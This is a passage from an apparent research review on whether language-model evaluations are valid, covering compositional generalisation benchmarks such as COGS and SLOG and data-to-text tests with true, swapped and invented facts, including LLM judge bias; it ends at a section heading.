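`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

Here `nmod.on` records that the cake is on the table. A model that connects each verb to the nearest noun would output `burn.theme(x5, x4)`, which means the table burned.

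Of the 21 kinds of test item, 18 are lexical and three are structural. Two of the structural kinds nest phrases more deeply than the training set does, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced."

Kim and Linzen trained three networks on COGS without pre-training. One was a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and two were LSTMs, an older type. All three answered 96% to 99% of ordinary test items correctly, but only 16% to 35% of the items that required generalisation. They got almost none of the structural items right. Raising the number of training examples for each withheld word from one to a hundred helped considerably with the lexical items but could not help with the structural ones.

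### What pre-training does to the design

Pre-trained models seemed to do much better. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) fine-tuned T5, a Google model pre-trained on about a trillion tokens of web text. The fine-tuned model answered 83% of the generalisation items correctly.

But ordinary web text is full of sentences in which someone sees, feeds or likes a hedgehog. T5 had been trained on many such sentences before it was trained on COGS, so the benchmark no longer tested whether the model could work out the word's use as an object from a single example. Psychologists avoid this problem by using invented words. In a 1958 experiment, children saw a picture of a "wug", then a picture of two, and had to supply the plural. If the experimenter had used "slug", a child could have answered by remembering "slugs".

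This is not contamination as defined earlier, because web text does not pair sentences about hedgehogs with COGS's logical forms. T5 still had to learn the notation from the training set, so withholding a use there is a fair test of whether a model can adapt to a new task when some words are missing from the examples. But COGS was meant to test whether a model can infer "Mary saw John" from "John saw Mary" without having seen sentences like both, and withholding a use only from the training set does not show that.

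### Replacing the withheld words

In 2022, the creators of COGS and a colleague measured how much T5's score depended on its earlier exposure to the withheld words. They replaced those words in both the sentences and the logical forms, left everything else unchanged, and fine-tuned T5 again.

In their first experiment, the replacements were strings of letters such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw". The team checked that none of these occurred in T5's pre-training corpus. T5 processes such a string as a series of fragments that appeared in other words during its training.

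In the second experiment, each replacement was a single new token added to T5's vocabulary. A model stores an embedding for each token, and pre-training adjusts it to reflect how the token is used. The new tokens had not been through pre-training, so the team tried three starting points for their embeddings: random numbers, the average of the existing embeddings with a little noise added, and leftover embeddings that T5's pre-training had never used.

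The team also added a control set of new sentences in which the replaced words appear in the same positions as in training. If "bahufowu" was a subject in training, it is a subject here too. This set shows how hard the words are to handle when the model does not have to generalise to a new position. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Withheld words | Familiar position | New position (lexical items) | All generalisation items |
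|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97 | 96 | 83 |
| Invented strings | 70–78 | 74–80 | 64–69 |
| New tokens, random start | 79 | 37 | 32 |
| New tokens, average start | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| New tokens, unused embeddings | 40 | 7 | 6 |

The team concludes from the first experiment that earlier studies overestimated T5's compositional generalisation by 14 to 19 points, and from the second that they overestimated it by about 51. The scores clearly depend on familiarity with the words, but the evidence from the two experiments conflicts on whether they also depend on having seen the withheld uses.

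With invented strings, T5 lost 19 to 27 points on words in familiar positions and about 17 to 22 points on words in new ones, so it lost no more where it had to generalise. The two sets contain somewhat different sentences, but they are probably about equally hard, since T5 did almost equally well on them with real words. The simplest explanation is that T5 sometimes mishandled the invented strings, perhaps by miscopying them, but could put them into new positions about as well as into familiar ones.

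The results were very different with new tokens. T5 learned the single training example for each word but usually could not extend it to a new position. The version with a random start lost 18 points in familiar positions and 60 in new ones, a difference of 42 points. The differences for the other two versions were 30 and 33 points.

### A replication on other benchmarks

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) extended the invented-string experiment to two more benchmarks. GeoQuery pairs human-written questions about geography with database queries. SCAN pairs simple commands, such as "turn left after jump twice", with sequences of actions. The researchers tested two pre-trained models, T5 and BART, alongside networks without pre-training. When invented strings replaced the words, accuracy fell sharply for the pre-trained models but not for the others.

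The networks without pre-training serve as a control, since they have nothing to remember. Their steady scores show that the new strings do not make the grammar of the task harder. However, these scores could hardly have changed, because "hedgehog" is as arbitrary as "bahufowu" to a network that starts from nothing, and exchanging them only changes a label. A pre-trained model loses everything it had learned about the word and may also have to process an unfamiliar series of fragments. The replication confirms that pre-trained models benefit from familiar words, but it cannot show whether they benefit from memory of the withheld uses or because they handle real words better in general.

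Orhan found that models pre-trained only on languages other than English, or even only on programming languages, generalised better on COGS than models trained from scratch. Their pre-training must therefore have taught them something more general than how particular English words are used.

### Are new tokens an unfair handicap?

The most obvious objection to the second experiment is that it damages the model. Every other word in T5 has an embedding that fits the rest of the network, but a new token starts with an arbitrary one, and a single example may be too little to correct it. The low scores could then result from the poorly fitted embedding and be weak evidence about the model's grasp of grammar.

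The team's checks rule out the simplest form of this objection, that T5 could not produce the new tokens. It reproduced the training examples containing them perfectly, and about 97% of its answers to the lexical items included at least one, but it usually put them in the wrong place or made some other error. Still, its accuracy in familiar positions was 38% to 79%, so the new words were themselves hard for it to handle.

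A comparison with a network without pre-training is more informative, though it supports both sides. With new tokens, a small T5 without pre-training answered 75% of the generalisation items correctly, whereas the fully pre-trained version answered 28%. The new tokens therefore do not make the task impossible. But every word in the first network starts with an arbitrary embedding, so the new ones are not at a disadvantage, whereas in the pre-trained network they are the only words that do not fit. The pre-trained network's lower score is what one would expect if this poor fit were the main problem.

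The team also pre-trained the small T5 on various amounts of Wikipedia text, and suggests that more pre-training made generalisation worse. The trend is uneven, however, as accuracy fell from 75% with no pre-training to 52% with 50 million tokens, then rose to 79% with 100 million and was 72% with a billion. The gap between familiar and new positions was at most 8 points in all of these models, compared with 48 in the fully pre-trained one. Most of the evidence that pre-training harms generalisation therefore comes from that one model, which was also the only one pre-trained on a different corpus.

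The starting embeddings made a large difference. T5 scored 32% when the new words started with random embeddings and 6% when they started with the average of its existing embeddings, although the sentences, the words' roles and the training examples were identical. Averaging gave 21 new words nearly the same starting point, which may have made them hard to tell apart. A system that had learned a rule for any noun should reach the same accuracy from either starting point, so T5 either lacked such a rule or could not apply it to words introduced in this way.

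For most practical purposes, invented strings are a fairer test than new tokens. Real users type unfamiliar names and technical terms, which a model processes as series of known fragments, and people in experiments also hear invented words made of familiar sounds. T5 kept about four fifths of its accuracy on the invented strings. New tokens matter to developers who add special symbols to a model's vocabulary, and to researchers studying whether a network works like a system of symbols and rules.

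### A rule and a frequency effect in one model

A model could also learn a rule correctly and still make mistakes because it has a poor grasp of particular words. Wei, Garrette and colleagues tested this in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) using BERT, an older model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained their own copies on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia so they could count how often each word and combination of words occurred.

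The rule was subject–verb agreement in English. Given "The section … nothing", BERT had to prefer "adds" to "add". The team compared three hypotheses. A system that followed the rule perfectly would identify the subject as singular and choose the singular verb, however rare the words were. A system that remembered only particular combinations would have to guess when a subject and verb had never occurred together. The third was a system that knows the rule but sometimes misjudges whether a word is singular or plural.

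Some of the sentences were real ones from Wikipedia, and others were nonsense, such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history." In the nonsense sentences, meaning gives no clues, so the subject alone determines the right verb form. The table gives error rates in per cent. The second row shows the results of a simple program that picks whichever verb form occurred more often with the subject.

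| | Real, pair seen | Real, pair unseen | Nonsense, pair seen | Nonsense, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Counting pairs | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |

On nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was only 2 percentage points higher when the subject and verb had never occurred together in its training text. Memorised pairs cannot explain this, because counting pairs does no better than chance on pairs that never occurred. BERT must have learned something about singular and plural that applies across words. The test is easier than COGS in one respect, since each noun and verb had appeared separately in BERT's training text, often many times.

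But word frequency also strongly affected BERT's choice of verb form. When the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, BERT made errors on 2.2% of the nonsense sentences. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, it made errors on 62.5%, which is worse than guessing. For instance, "combat" occurred 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun, so BERT would tend to choose "combat" even after a singular subject.

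Common words differ from rare ones in many ways, so these figures alone do not prove that frequency caused the errors. Wei and colleagues therefore changed how often particular verb forms occurred in the training text and retrained BERT. They found that both a form's own frequency and its frequency relative to the competing form affected BERT's choices.

They also examined BERT's internal representations to see where the errors arose. Errors on rare verbs mostly came from failing to learn whether the form was singular or plural, which fits the third hypothesis. The preference for the more common of two forms did not fit it, because BERT sometimes chose the common form even when its representations distinguished singular from plural. The agreement rule and the preference for common forms seem to have competed in those cases.

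A semantic parser can pick up misleading habits from its fine-tuning data as well as from pre-training. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on GeoQuery. For a question about which river flows through a place, the model wrote `loc_2`, the function for being located there, instead of `traverse_2`, the function for passing through. In the fine-tuning examples, `loc_2` followed `river` 51 times and `traverse_2` followed it four times. In 72% of the model's errors on this test, the sequence it wrote was more common in the fine-tuning examples than the correct one.

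### Structures are harder than words

Networks can solve most of the lexical items in COGS without pre-training. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 81% as the best published COGS score for a Transformer that was not pre-trained. Since that model scored zero on the structural items, it must have answered about 95% of the lexical ones correctly. Lexical generalisation therefore does not require memory from pre-training, even if T5 relied on it.

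COGS has few structural items, so Li and colleagues built SLOG, a benchmark with 17 kinds of item, all structural. Three come from COGS. The other 14 include clauses in new positions, such as "The cat that froze smiled" after training sentences like "Noah saw the cat that froze", and new kinds of question. The scoring ignores differences in the order and numbering of a logical form's parts that don't affect its meaning. The table compares percentage accuracy on the two benchmarks. LLaMA is an early version of Meta's open language model. The AM-Parser uses a pre-trained network to label each word, then uses hand-written rules to combine the labels.

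| System | COGS, all | COGS, structural | SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 81 | 0 | 27 |
| T5 | 83 | 3 | 41 |
| LLaMA | – | – | 40 |
| AM-Parser | 78 | 90 | 71 |

T5 scored 83% on COGS overall but failed almost completely on the structural items. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites other models that reached nearly 90% on the lexical items and nearly 0% on the structural ones.

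Pre-training should have made the structural items easier too. Sentences with a phrase attached to the subject, like "The cake on the table burned", are common in English, and T5 must have processed millions of them. It still failed when the logical forms in its fine-tuning data attached such phrases only to objects. Pre-training on an English structure is evidently not enough for a model to translate it into an unfamiliar notation.

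The errors follow a pattern. Each test sentence below has a phrase like "on the mat" in a position where no training sentence had one. Accuracy is again in per cent.

| Test sentence | No pre-training | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 |
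| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 |

In the last two sentences, the mat comes between the verb and a noun that belongs with it. The models often connected the verb to the nearer noun instead, so they parsed "A cat on the mat froze" as if the mat froze. That shortcut works for nearly all the training sentences. Pre-training weakened this tendency, especially in LLaMA, but did not remove it.

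Li and colleagues concede that their design has the same weakness as COGS, because they cannot withhold a structure from a model's pre-training. The best exception is deep centre embedding, in which clauses sit inside one another, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held", because more than three levels are very rare in ordinary text. After training on sentences with up to four levels, T5, LLaMA and the Transformer without pre-training all scored zero on sentences with five to twelve. People can hardly follow such sentences either, though, so failing on them is weak evidence about whether the models understand ordinary language.

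### Larger models and newer parsers

Size alone did not solve the problem in models of that period. Qiu and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models, of up to 62 billion parameters, mostly did no better on compositional tests than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. In-context learning improved with size, but even a model with 540 billion parameters using it usually scored below much smaller fine-tuned models.

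The highest recent scores on SLOG come from specialised parsers. In *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), Wei used a pre-trained network to assign each word a grammatical type. Fixed rules then combined the types, taking into account whether a verb needs a noun on its left or right. Accuracy was 75.9% with BERT and 90.7% with a larger network. These scores are not evidence that the networks had learned to combine structures, because the fixed rules did that. Wei also chose the types to cover SLOG's constructions and added some specifically for its relative clauses and questions.

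An earlier parser, from Wei's *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), learns its rules from data and scored 67.3%. Wei sorted the questions that contain phrases like "beside a car" by structure and found that the parser answered every question of six types correctly and none of the other four. Its average on these questions, 41.4%, is therefore misleading because it looks like partial understanding. The parser could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" but failed whenever the question word stood for an object of an active verb. Wei attributes these failures to a lack of questions in the training data, but SLOG's training set includes questions such as "What did Emma see?", so there must be another reason.

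Two literature searches found no COGS or SLOG scores for the large chat models of 2025 and 2026, though some may exist, and the July 2026 study by Wei still uses T5 and the first LLaMA for comparison. The newer models might score much higher, since they are far more capable in general. However, both benchmarks are on GitHub with their logical forms, so high scores could also come from contamination in the strict sense. New sentences from the same grammar, with invented words and a changed notation, would be a better test and easy to generate.

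## Describing false and invented facts

The COGS experiments tested models on unfamiliar words. In data-to-text generation, the main concern is that a model may state familiar facts from memory. Researchers can check for this by giving models data that is false or invented.

### Why a high WebNLG score is ambiguous

WebNLG pairs triples from DBpedia with short texts that people wrote about them. Its 2020 test set has 1,779 inputs, with about 2.5 reference texts each. Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) point out in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* that all of WebNLG had been online for more than three years when they launched their evaluation in February 2024.

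Models have probably been trained on the facts as well as the reference texts, because DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, which *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) describes as a common source of pre-training data. As with Termite, researchers may also have exposed commercial models to the test items by evaluating them, a risk that *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) examines.

This makes progress on WebNLG hard to interpret. The best system in the 2020 contest scored 54 on BLEU, a common measure based on wording shared with reference texts. GPT-3.5 scored 42 in 2023 without worked examples. By October 2026, Priyanka and colleagues had measured 55 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model that received three worked examples. Better writing, the examples and greater exposure to the references could each explain part of the increase over GPT-3.5.

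Priyanka and colleagues checked 110 texts by the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra by hand. Nine contained unsupported additions, and the only other error was one omission. Since WebNLG's facts are true, such an addition could be a remembered fact or just a plausible guess, and checking by hand does not establish which.

### One graph with three sets of names

Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, kept the structure of the data and changed the names. They took 70 small graphs about people from Wikidata, each with seven connected triples, and made two further versions of each. In the swapped (counterfactual) version, they replaced each entity with a random one of the same type, such as one person with another. In the invented (fictional) version, they used names that GPT-3 had made up.

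Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, illustrate the three versions with these triples:

```
Barack_Obama | birthYear | 1961
Lady_Gaga    | birthYear | 1961
Wonyer_Lator | birthYear | 4397
```

A model cannot remember anything about Wonyer Lator, but it may well have learned that Lady Gaga was born in 1986. If a model relies on remembered facts, it should do worse on both altered versions than on the true one. If its memory also overrides the input, it should do worst on the swapped version.

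Swapping can make the data odd as well as false. Axelsson and Skantze sorted the dates so that fewer people would die before they were born, but in one of their graphs a person born in 1975 still competes in a sporting event in 1970. Writing coherently about such a person may be hard even for a system with no memory of the facts.

GPT-3.5 turned the first triple of each graph into a sentence and then had to insert the other six without adding anything else. Axelsson and Skantze checked the results themselves because the crowdworkers they had hired agreed with one another barely more than chance. The first three numeric columns count triples, out of 490 for each version.

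| Version | Stated correctly | Left out | Contradicted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Swapped | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Invented | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

GPT-3.5 stated about 96% of the triples correctly in every version, so it did not need to know the facts. However, it contradicted true triples more often than invented ones and omitted true ones less often. Axelsson and Skantze conclude that a model's knowledge affects how likely it is to misstate or omit a fact.

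Statistical tests support a difference between the true and invented versions, but they treat the seven triples in a text as independent, which probably overstates the evidence. If memory overrode the input, contradictions should have been most common with swapped facts, but they were most common with true ones.

The added information did not differ significantly between versions, and the published list of additions suggests why. In all three versions, GPT-3.5 wrote that people were "survived by" relatives, although the data did not mention who had outlived whom. The phrase is common in obituaries, so a model could add it without knowing anything about the person. A few additions to the true version look like remembered facts, such as the identity of Raghad Hussein's mother. Swapped facts led to a different kind of addition. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote that a gallery held someone's paintings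 "despite" the painter being a pharaoh.

The experiment had no control to show how much harder the altered data was to describe.

### Six test sets and a rule-based control

A 2024 contest supplied the missing control. GEM, an initiative for evaluating text generation, invited teams to run their systems on true, swapped and invented versions of WebNLG's 2020 test set and of a new set of 1,800 Wikidata inputs about people. The new set had 74 relations that do not appear in WebNLG. Teams submitted their texts in April 2024, and Sedoc and colleagues published the human ratings in October 2025.

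The organisers drew 180 inputs from each of the six test sets, 30 of each size from two to seven triples. At least two people rated every text from 1 to 7 on four criteria: no omissions, no additions, grammaticality and fluency. Their instructions were to compare the text with the input and disregard whether the facts were true.

The control is RDFpyrealb, a program with hand-written rules. It expresses each relation as a verb phrase, inserts the names and joins sentences that share a subject.

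SaarLST, the top-rated system overall, searches WebNLG's training data for examples with similar relations and puts them into a prompt for two open models, Mixtral and Command-R. All three versions of an input have the same relations, so the choice of examples should not favour the true version.

Three other systems use fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters. DipInfo-UniTo and DCU-NLG-PBN use Mistral, and OSU CompLing uses Llama 2. DCU-NLG-Small generates text with rules and then rephrases it with a small T5 model. A seventh system, which used GPT-4, took part only in the WebNLG half.

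### Comparing the falls

The "no additions" ratings are the most relevant to memory, because remembered facts would be additions. When the facts were swapped, SaarLST's average rating fell from 5.88 to 5.33, while RDFpyrealb's fell only from 5.27 to 5.19. The difference between the falls is

(5.88 − 5.33) − (5.27 − 5.19) = 0.55 − 0.08 = 0.47.

For invented facts, it is

(5.88 − 5.76) − (5.27 − 5.25) = 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10.

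The table does the same for the other systems. The last two columns give each system's fall minus RDFpyrealb's.

| System | True | Swapped | Invented | Extra fall, swapped | Extra fall, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | – | – |
| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
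| OSU CompLing | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The organisers tested whether systems' scores differed on the same inputs, but not whether their scores fell by different amounts. In those tests, two systems' scores had to differ by nearly a quarter of a point to be significantly different. Comparing two falls involves four averages instead of two, so the difference would need to be about a third of a point. By that rough standard, SaarLST's extra fall of 0.47 on swapped facts is probably real, but its extra fall of 0.10 on invented facts could easily be chance.

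SaarLST therefore described entities that do not exist about as faithfully as real ones, which it could not have done by recalling facts about them. Its score fell more on swapped facts, as one would expect if remembered facts sometimes interfered with the input. Even so, the drop of 0.47 was only 8% of the scale's six-point range, and SaarLST still did at least as well as the rule-based program on swapped facts.

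Not all the other systems show this pattern. The scores of DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing fell more on invented facts than on swapped ones, although models have no memorised facts that conflict with invented ones. OSU CompLing had the largest extra drop on invented facts, even though its team had fine-tuned the system on synthetic examples of all three kinds.

DCU-NLG-Small's extra fall on swapped facts is also hard to explain by memory. Rules produce the system's first draft, so the extra fall probably comes from the T5 model that rephrases the draft. That model has only about 0.2 billion parameters and can store comparatively few facts, yet the extra fall was slightly larger than SaarLST's. The model may instead garble unusual statements when it rephrases them.

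### Other explanations for the falls

If models had memorised WebNLG's reference texts, swapping the facts should have hurt them more on WebNLG than on the new Wikidata inputs. SaarLST's extra fall was almost the same on both, at 0.47 on WebNLG and 0.44 on Wikidata. The average across the five systems was 0.39 on WebNLG and 0.33 on Wikidata. Memorised reference texts therefore explain little of the loss, although the models could have known the underlying facts in both sets.

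Ratings for grammaticality also fell, which is harder to attribute to remembered facts. On swapped facts, SaarLST's rating fell from 6.18 to 5.95 while RDFpyrealb's rose from 4.32 to 4.38, so SaarLST had an extra fall of 0.29 relative to RDFpyrealb. For three of the five systems, the extra fall was larger in grammaticality than in "no additions".

Odd combinations of facts may have led the models to write awkward sentences. Raters may also have marked down texts that seemed absurd, despite their instructions. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that their raters let a text's style influence their judgement of its accuracy, since the two ratings were strongly correlated. Subtracting RDFpyrealb's fall removes any bias against absurd texts only if absurd facts bothered raters equally in fluent and clumsy prose.

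The Spanish ratings partly check the English ones, because DCU-NLG-PBN produced its Spanish texts by machine-translating its English ones. In English, its "no additions" rating fell by 0.43 on swapped facts and 0.20 on invented ones. In Spanish, which a separate group of people rated, it fell by 0.48 and 0.22. The English results are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one group of raters, though both groups could have marked texts down for being false. The Spanish ratings have no control, because no purely rule-based system took part in Spanish.

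Most of these systems also have several components, and errors can come from any of them. The GPT-4 system's "no additions" rating on WebNLG fell from 5.82 on true facts to 5.29 on swapped ones, while RDFpyrealb's stayed at 5.41. The GPT-4 system also had fairly low ratings for omissions. But Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025) report in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* that an older model that ordered the triples sometimes dropped a few before they reached GPT-4, so those omissions are not evidence for or against GPT-4 relying on memory.

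### New inputs about familiar people

The Wikidata inputs were new, so systems that depended on exposure to WebNLG should have done worse on them. Sedoc and colleagues found a clear drop only for the systems with rule-based generators. Averaged over the three versions, RDFpyrealb's "no additions" rating fell from 5.47 on WebNLG to 5.00 on Wikidata, and DCU-NLG-Small's fell from 4.50 to 4.12. SaarLST and DipInfo-UniTo improved, while the other two systems fell by about 0.15.

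The organisers caution that the language models may have done well because their training text included the matching Wikipedia pages. The invented inputs roughly test this explanation, since no Wikipedia page describes an invented person. On true facts, the four systems that mainly rely on language models scored an average of 0.26 points higher on Wikidata than on WebNLG, while the rule-based RDFpyrealb scored 0.27 lower, a difference of 0.53. On invented facts, the four systems scored 0.18 lower and RDFpyrealb 0.70 lower, a difference of 0.52. The models' gain relative to RDFpyrealb was therefore almost the same when they could not have known the facts.

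A likelier reason is that the models had learned how English expresses many relations, while RDFpyrealb's rules suited WebNLG's relations better than the 74 new ones. A text in the organisers' instructions to the judges illustrates the problem. Given a triple stating that Marcus Aurelius's position was Roman emperor, an unnamed system wrote that he "plays in Roman emperor".

RDFpyrealb is therefore not a neutral control for comparing WebNLG with Wikidata. It cannot memorise facts, but its results still depend on which relations its author prepared for. The comparison between true, swapped and invented facts avoids this problem because all three use the same relations.

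### Different verdicts from judges and word counts

Four language models also rated the texts on the same criteria as the human raters. Their average "no additions" rating for SaarLST fell from 6.86 on true facts to 6.66 on swapped ones, while RDFpyrealb's fell from 6.73 to 6.68. SaarLST's rating fell by 0.15 more than RDFpyrealb's, compared with 0.47 more in the human ratings.

This could mean that the judges missed additions or that the human raters were too harsh on false statements. The judges also gave most texts nearly full marks, which leaves little room for differences between scores. Their average deduction for SaarLST's texts more than doubled, from 0.14 points on true facts to 0.34 on swapped ones. The human raters' deductions were much larger but rose by only about half, from 1.12 to 1.67. The choice of judge also matters, as Kochelka and colleagues found with Czech and Slovak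 facts.

Scores based on counting shared words can even contradict human ratings. On the Wikidata inputs, DCU-NLG-PBN's BLEU score was 24 for true facts and 30 for swapped ones, although people rated its texts lower for swapped facts on all four criteria. BLEU rose in the same way for nearly every system. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the reference texts, which the organisers collected for the contest, one for each input.

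Human raters gave WebNLG's human-written reference texts surprisingly low scores. Among eight sets of texts on the true WebNLG inputs, the reference texts came sixth for both omissions and additions, and seventh for grammaticality and fluency. The rule-based program was rated better on omissions and additions. In earlier WebNLG contests, human-written texts had been in the first or second group.

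The original writers worked under constraints meant to ensure accuracy, which may have made their texts less natural. Raters used to fluent machine-written prose may also have judged these texts more harshly. The model judges rated the human-written texts more favourably and placed them in the top group for omissions.

These ratings are another reason to be cautious about BLEU. A model that recited WebNLG's references would get a perfect BLEU score, but people would rate its texts below those of several systems in the contest. DCU-NLG-Small, which has a component fine-tuned on WebNLG, got a BLEU score of 51 on the full test set, while SaarLST got 40. On the sample that people rated, SaarLST came first for avoiding omissions and DCU-NLG-Small came last.

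## Describing facts that models are unlikely to know

The GEM contest altered facts that models had probably encountered often. In September 2026, Kochelka and colleagues repeated the comparison of true, swapped and invented facts, using much newer models and local facts from Czechia and Slovakia, each obscure outside its own country.

### Local knowledge in three versions

The facts come from *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl et al., 2025), a set of questions collected from native speakers, who browsed their local Wikipedia for facts well known in their country but largely unknown abroad. As a rough guide, at least 10,000 people should know each fact. The best open models answered just over 40% of the text questions correctly. Since the facts are on Wikipedia, they are better described as rare than unseen.

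Kochelka and colleagues had a language model turn each question and answer into triples, then made swapped and invented versions in the same way as the GEM contest. This produced 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples: 1,023 true, 912 swapped and 912 invented.

Nine open models with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters then described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a related language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of all 102,492 texts from 1 to 5. It was instructed to give full marks to any statement that matched the input, even an absurd one.

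In a separate prompt, the team also asked each model to classify an input as true, false or fictional. They used the answers to check whether a model wrote less faithfully about data it did not classify as true.

### Small losses on swapped and invented facts

The table shows average faithfulness for the 912 facts that had all three versions.

| Models | True | Invented | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
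| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Swapping the facts lowered the score by 0.049 points before rounding, and inventing them lowered it by 0.030. Both drops are tiny, but too consistent to be chance. Invented facts cannot conflict with memory, so that drop must have another cause, such as unfamiliar names. If other causes lowered the score for swapped facts by the same amount, conflict with memory would account for only the remaining 0.019 points.

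Model size and output language mattered far more. On true facts, the large models scored 1.14 points higher than the small ones. The average score across all inputs was 4.87 in English but 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, where the small models scored only 1.43. These gaps partly reflect the scoring rules, because a text in the wrong language scored 1 even if its facts were right.

Whether the models labelled an input true or false also made little difference to their scores. The large models scored 4.94 on inputs they labelled true and 4.92 on those they labelled false. The medium models did slightly better on inputs they labelled false. Two of the three small models also did better on inputs they labelled false. As a group, the small models scored 3.88 on inputs they labelled true and 3.44 on those they labelled false, which seems to fit the memory account, but the most faithful of the three labelled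 94% of the inputs true, so its texts raised the group's average for that label. The small models' labels were also hardly better than guesses.

In a few cases, outside knowledge clearly overrode the input. Llama 4 Scout restored 1620 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not been born yet. Tiny Aya, a small model, received the false fact that Austria's short name is "PIENAP" and instead wrote that Austria is a country in the heart of Europe.

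The team tried to prevent such corrections by telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. The average score fell by only 0.012 points. The original prompt already included instructions to use only the given facts and to keep all dates and numbers, so the extra instruction may have added little.

### How a judge's bias can look like a model's mistake

The team had first used a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores for the same texts showed a loss of 0.177 points from swapped facts instead of 0.049. With only that judge, the team could easily have concluded that the models' memories were interfering with their writing.

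A judge can create this impression by letting the truth of a statement influence its rating. Suppose the input dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and a model writes exactly that. The text deserves a 5, but a judge that knows the real date might give it a 4. The lost point then counts as the writer's mistake. DeepSeek would only have to deduct one undeserved point from about one in eight swapped texts to produce the difference between the two judges. More generally,

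measured loss = real loss + (judge's leniency on true facts − judge's leniency on swapped facts).

If a judge is equally harsh or lenient on both versions, its bias cancels out, but rating more texts does not remove a bias that depends on the version.

To choose between the judges, the researchers rated 540 texts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one or how the judge had rated it. They used these ratings to improve the judge's instructions, and later rated another 108 texts as a fresh test. The table gives agreement as a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

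| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in faithfulness on swapped facts | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| Loss in fluency on swapped facts | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| Agreement with people, first 540 texts | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with people, 108 fresh texts | 0.71 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the fresh texts, probably because the team had refined the instructions by testing them on DeepSeek and fitted them too closely to the first sample. On that sample, 81% of its ratings were within one point of the human rating, which might have seemed good enough. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a judge's errors fall equally on true and swapped facts.

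The judges disagreed even more about particular errors. In the large models' texts, Kimi found unsupported information in 0.6% of cases where the writer had taken the input to be true and 0.7% where it had taken the input to be false. DeepSeek's figures were 3.2% and 10.7%. DeepSeek's judgements alone would suggest that unsupported information is about three times as common when the writer takes the input to be false, while Kimi's would suggest no effect.

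A further experiment suggests that DeepSeek was marking texts down for being false. When the team told it which kind of input each text described, its ratings of swapped texts rose by 0.25 points, while its ratings of true ones hardly changed. It seems to have overcorrected, since its agreement with people got worse. Kimi's ratings changed little more than they did when the team ran the same prompt twice. However, DeepSeek did not give notably low ratings to the texts it classified as false when asked, so the exact source of its bias is unclear.

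Kimi's ratings were not neutral either. On the 648 texts that people had rated, they were higher than the human ratings by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for swapped ones. By the formula above, this difference would add 0.19 points to the measured loss, about four times the entire loss found with Kimi's ratings. The real loss could therefore be zero, but 0.19 can't simply be subtracted from the main result, because the team chose the sample to include many flawed texts, where ratings have more room to differ.

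The problem also occurs outside data-to-text generation. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), GPT-4o judged answers to questions about a passage. One passage said that people can treat most toothaches at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. When asked whether home treatment is possible, the model being tested gave the expected answer, "yes", and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the people.

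### What the small effect supports

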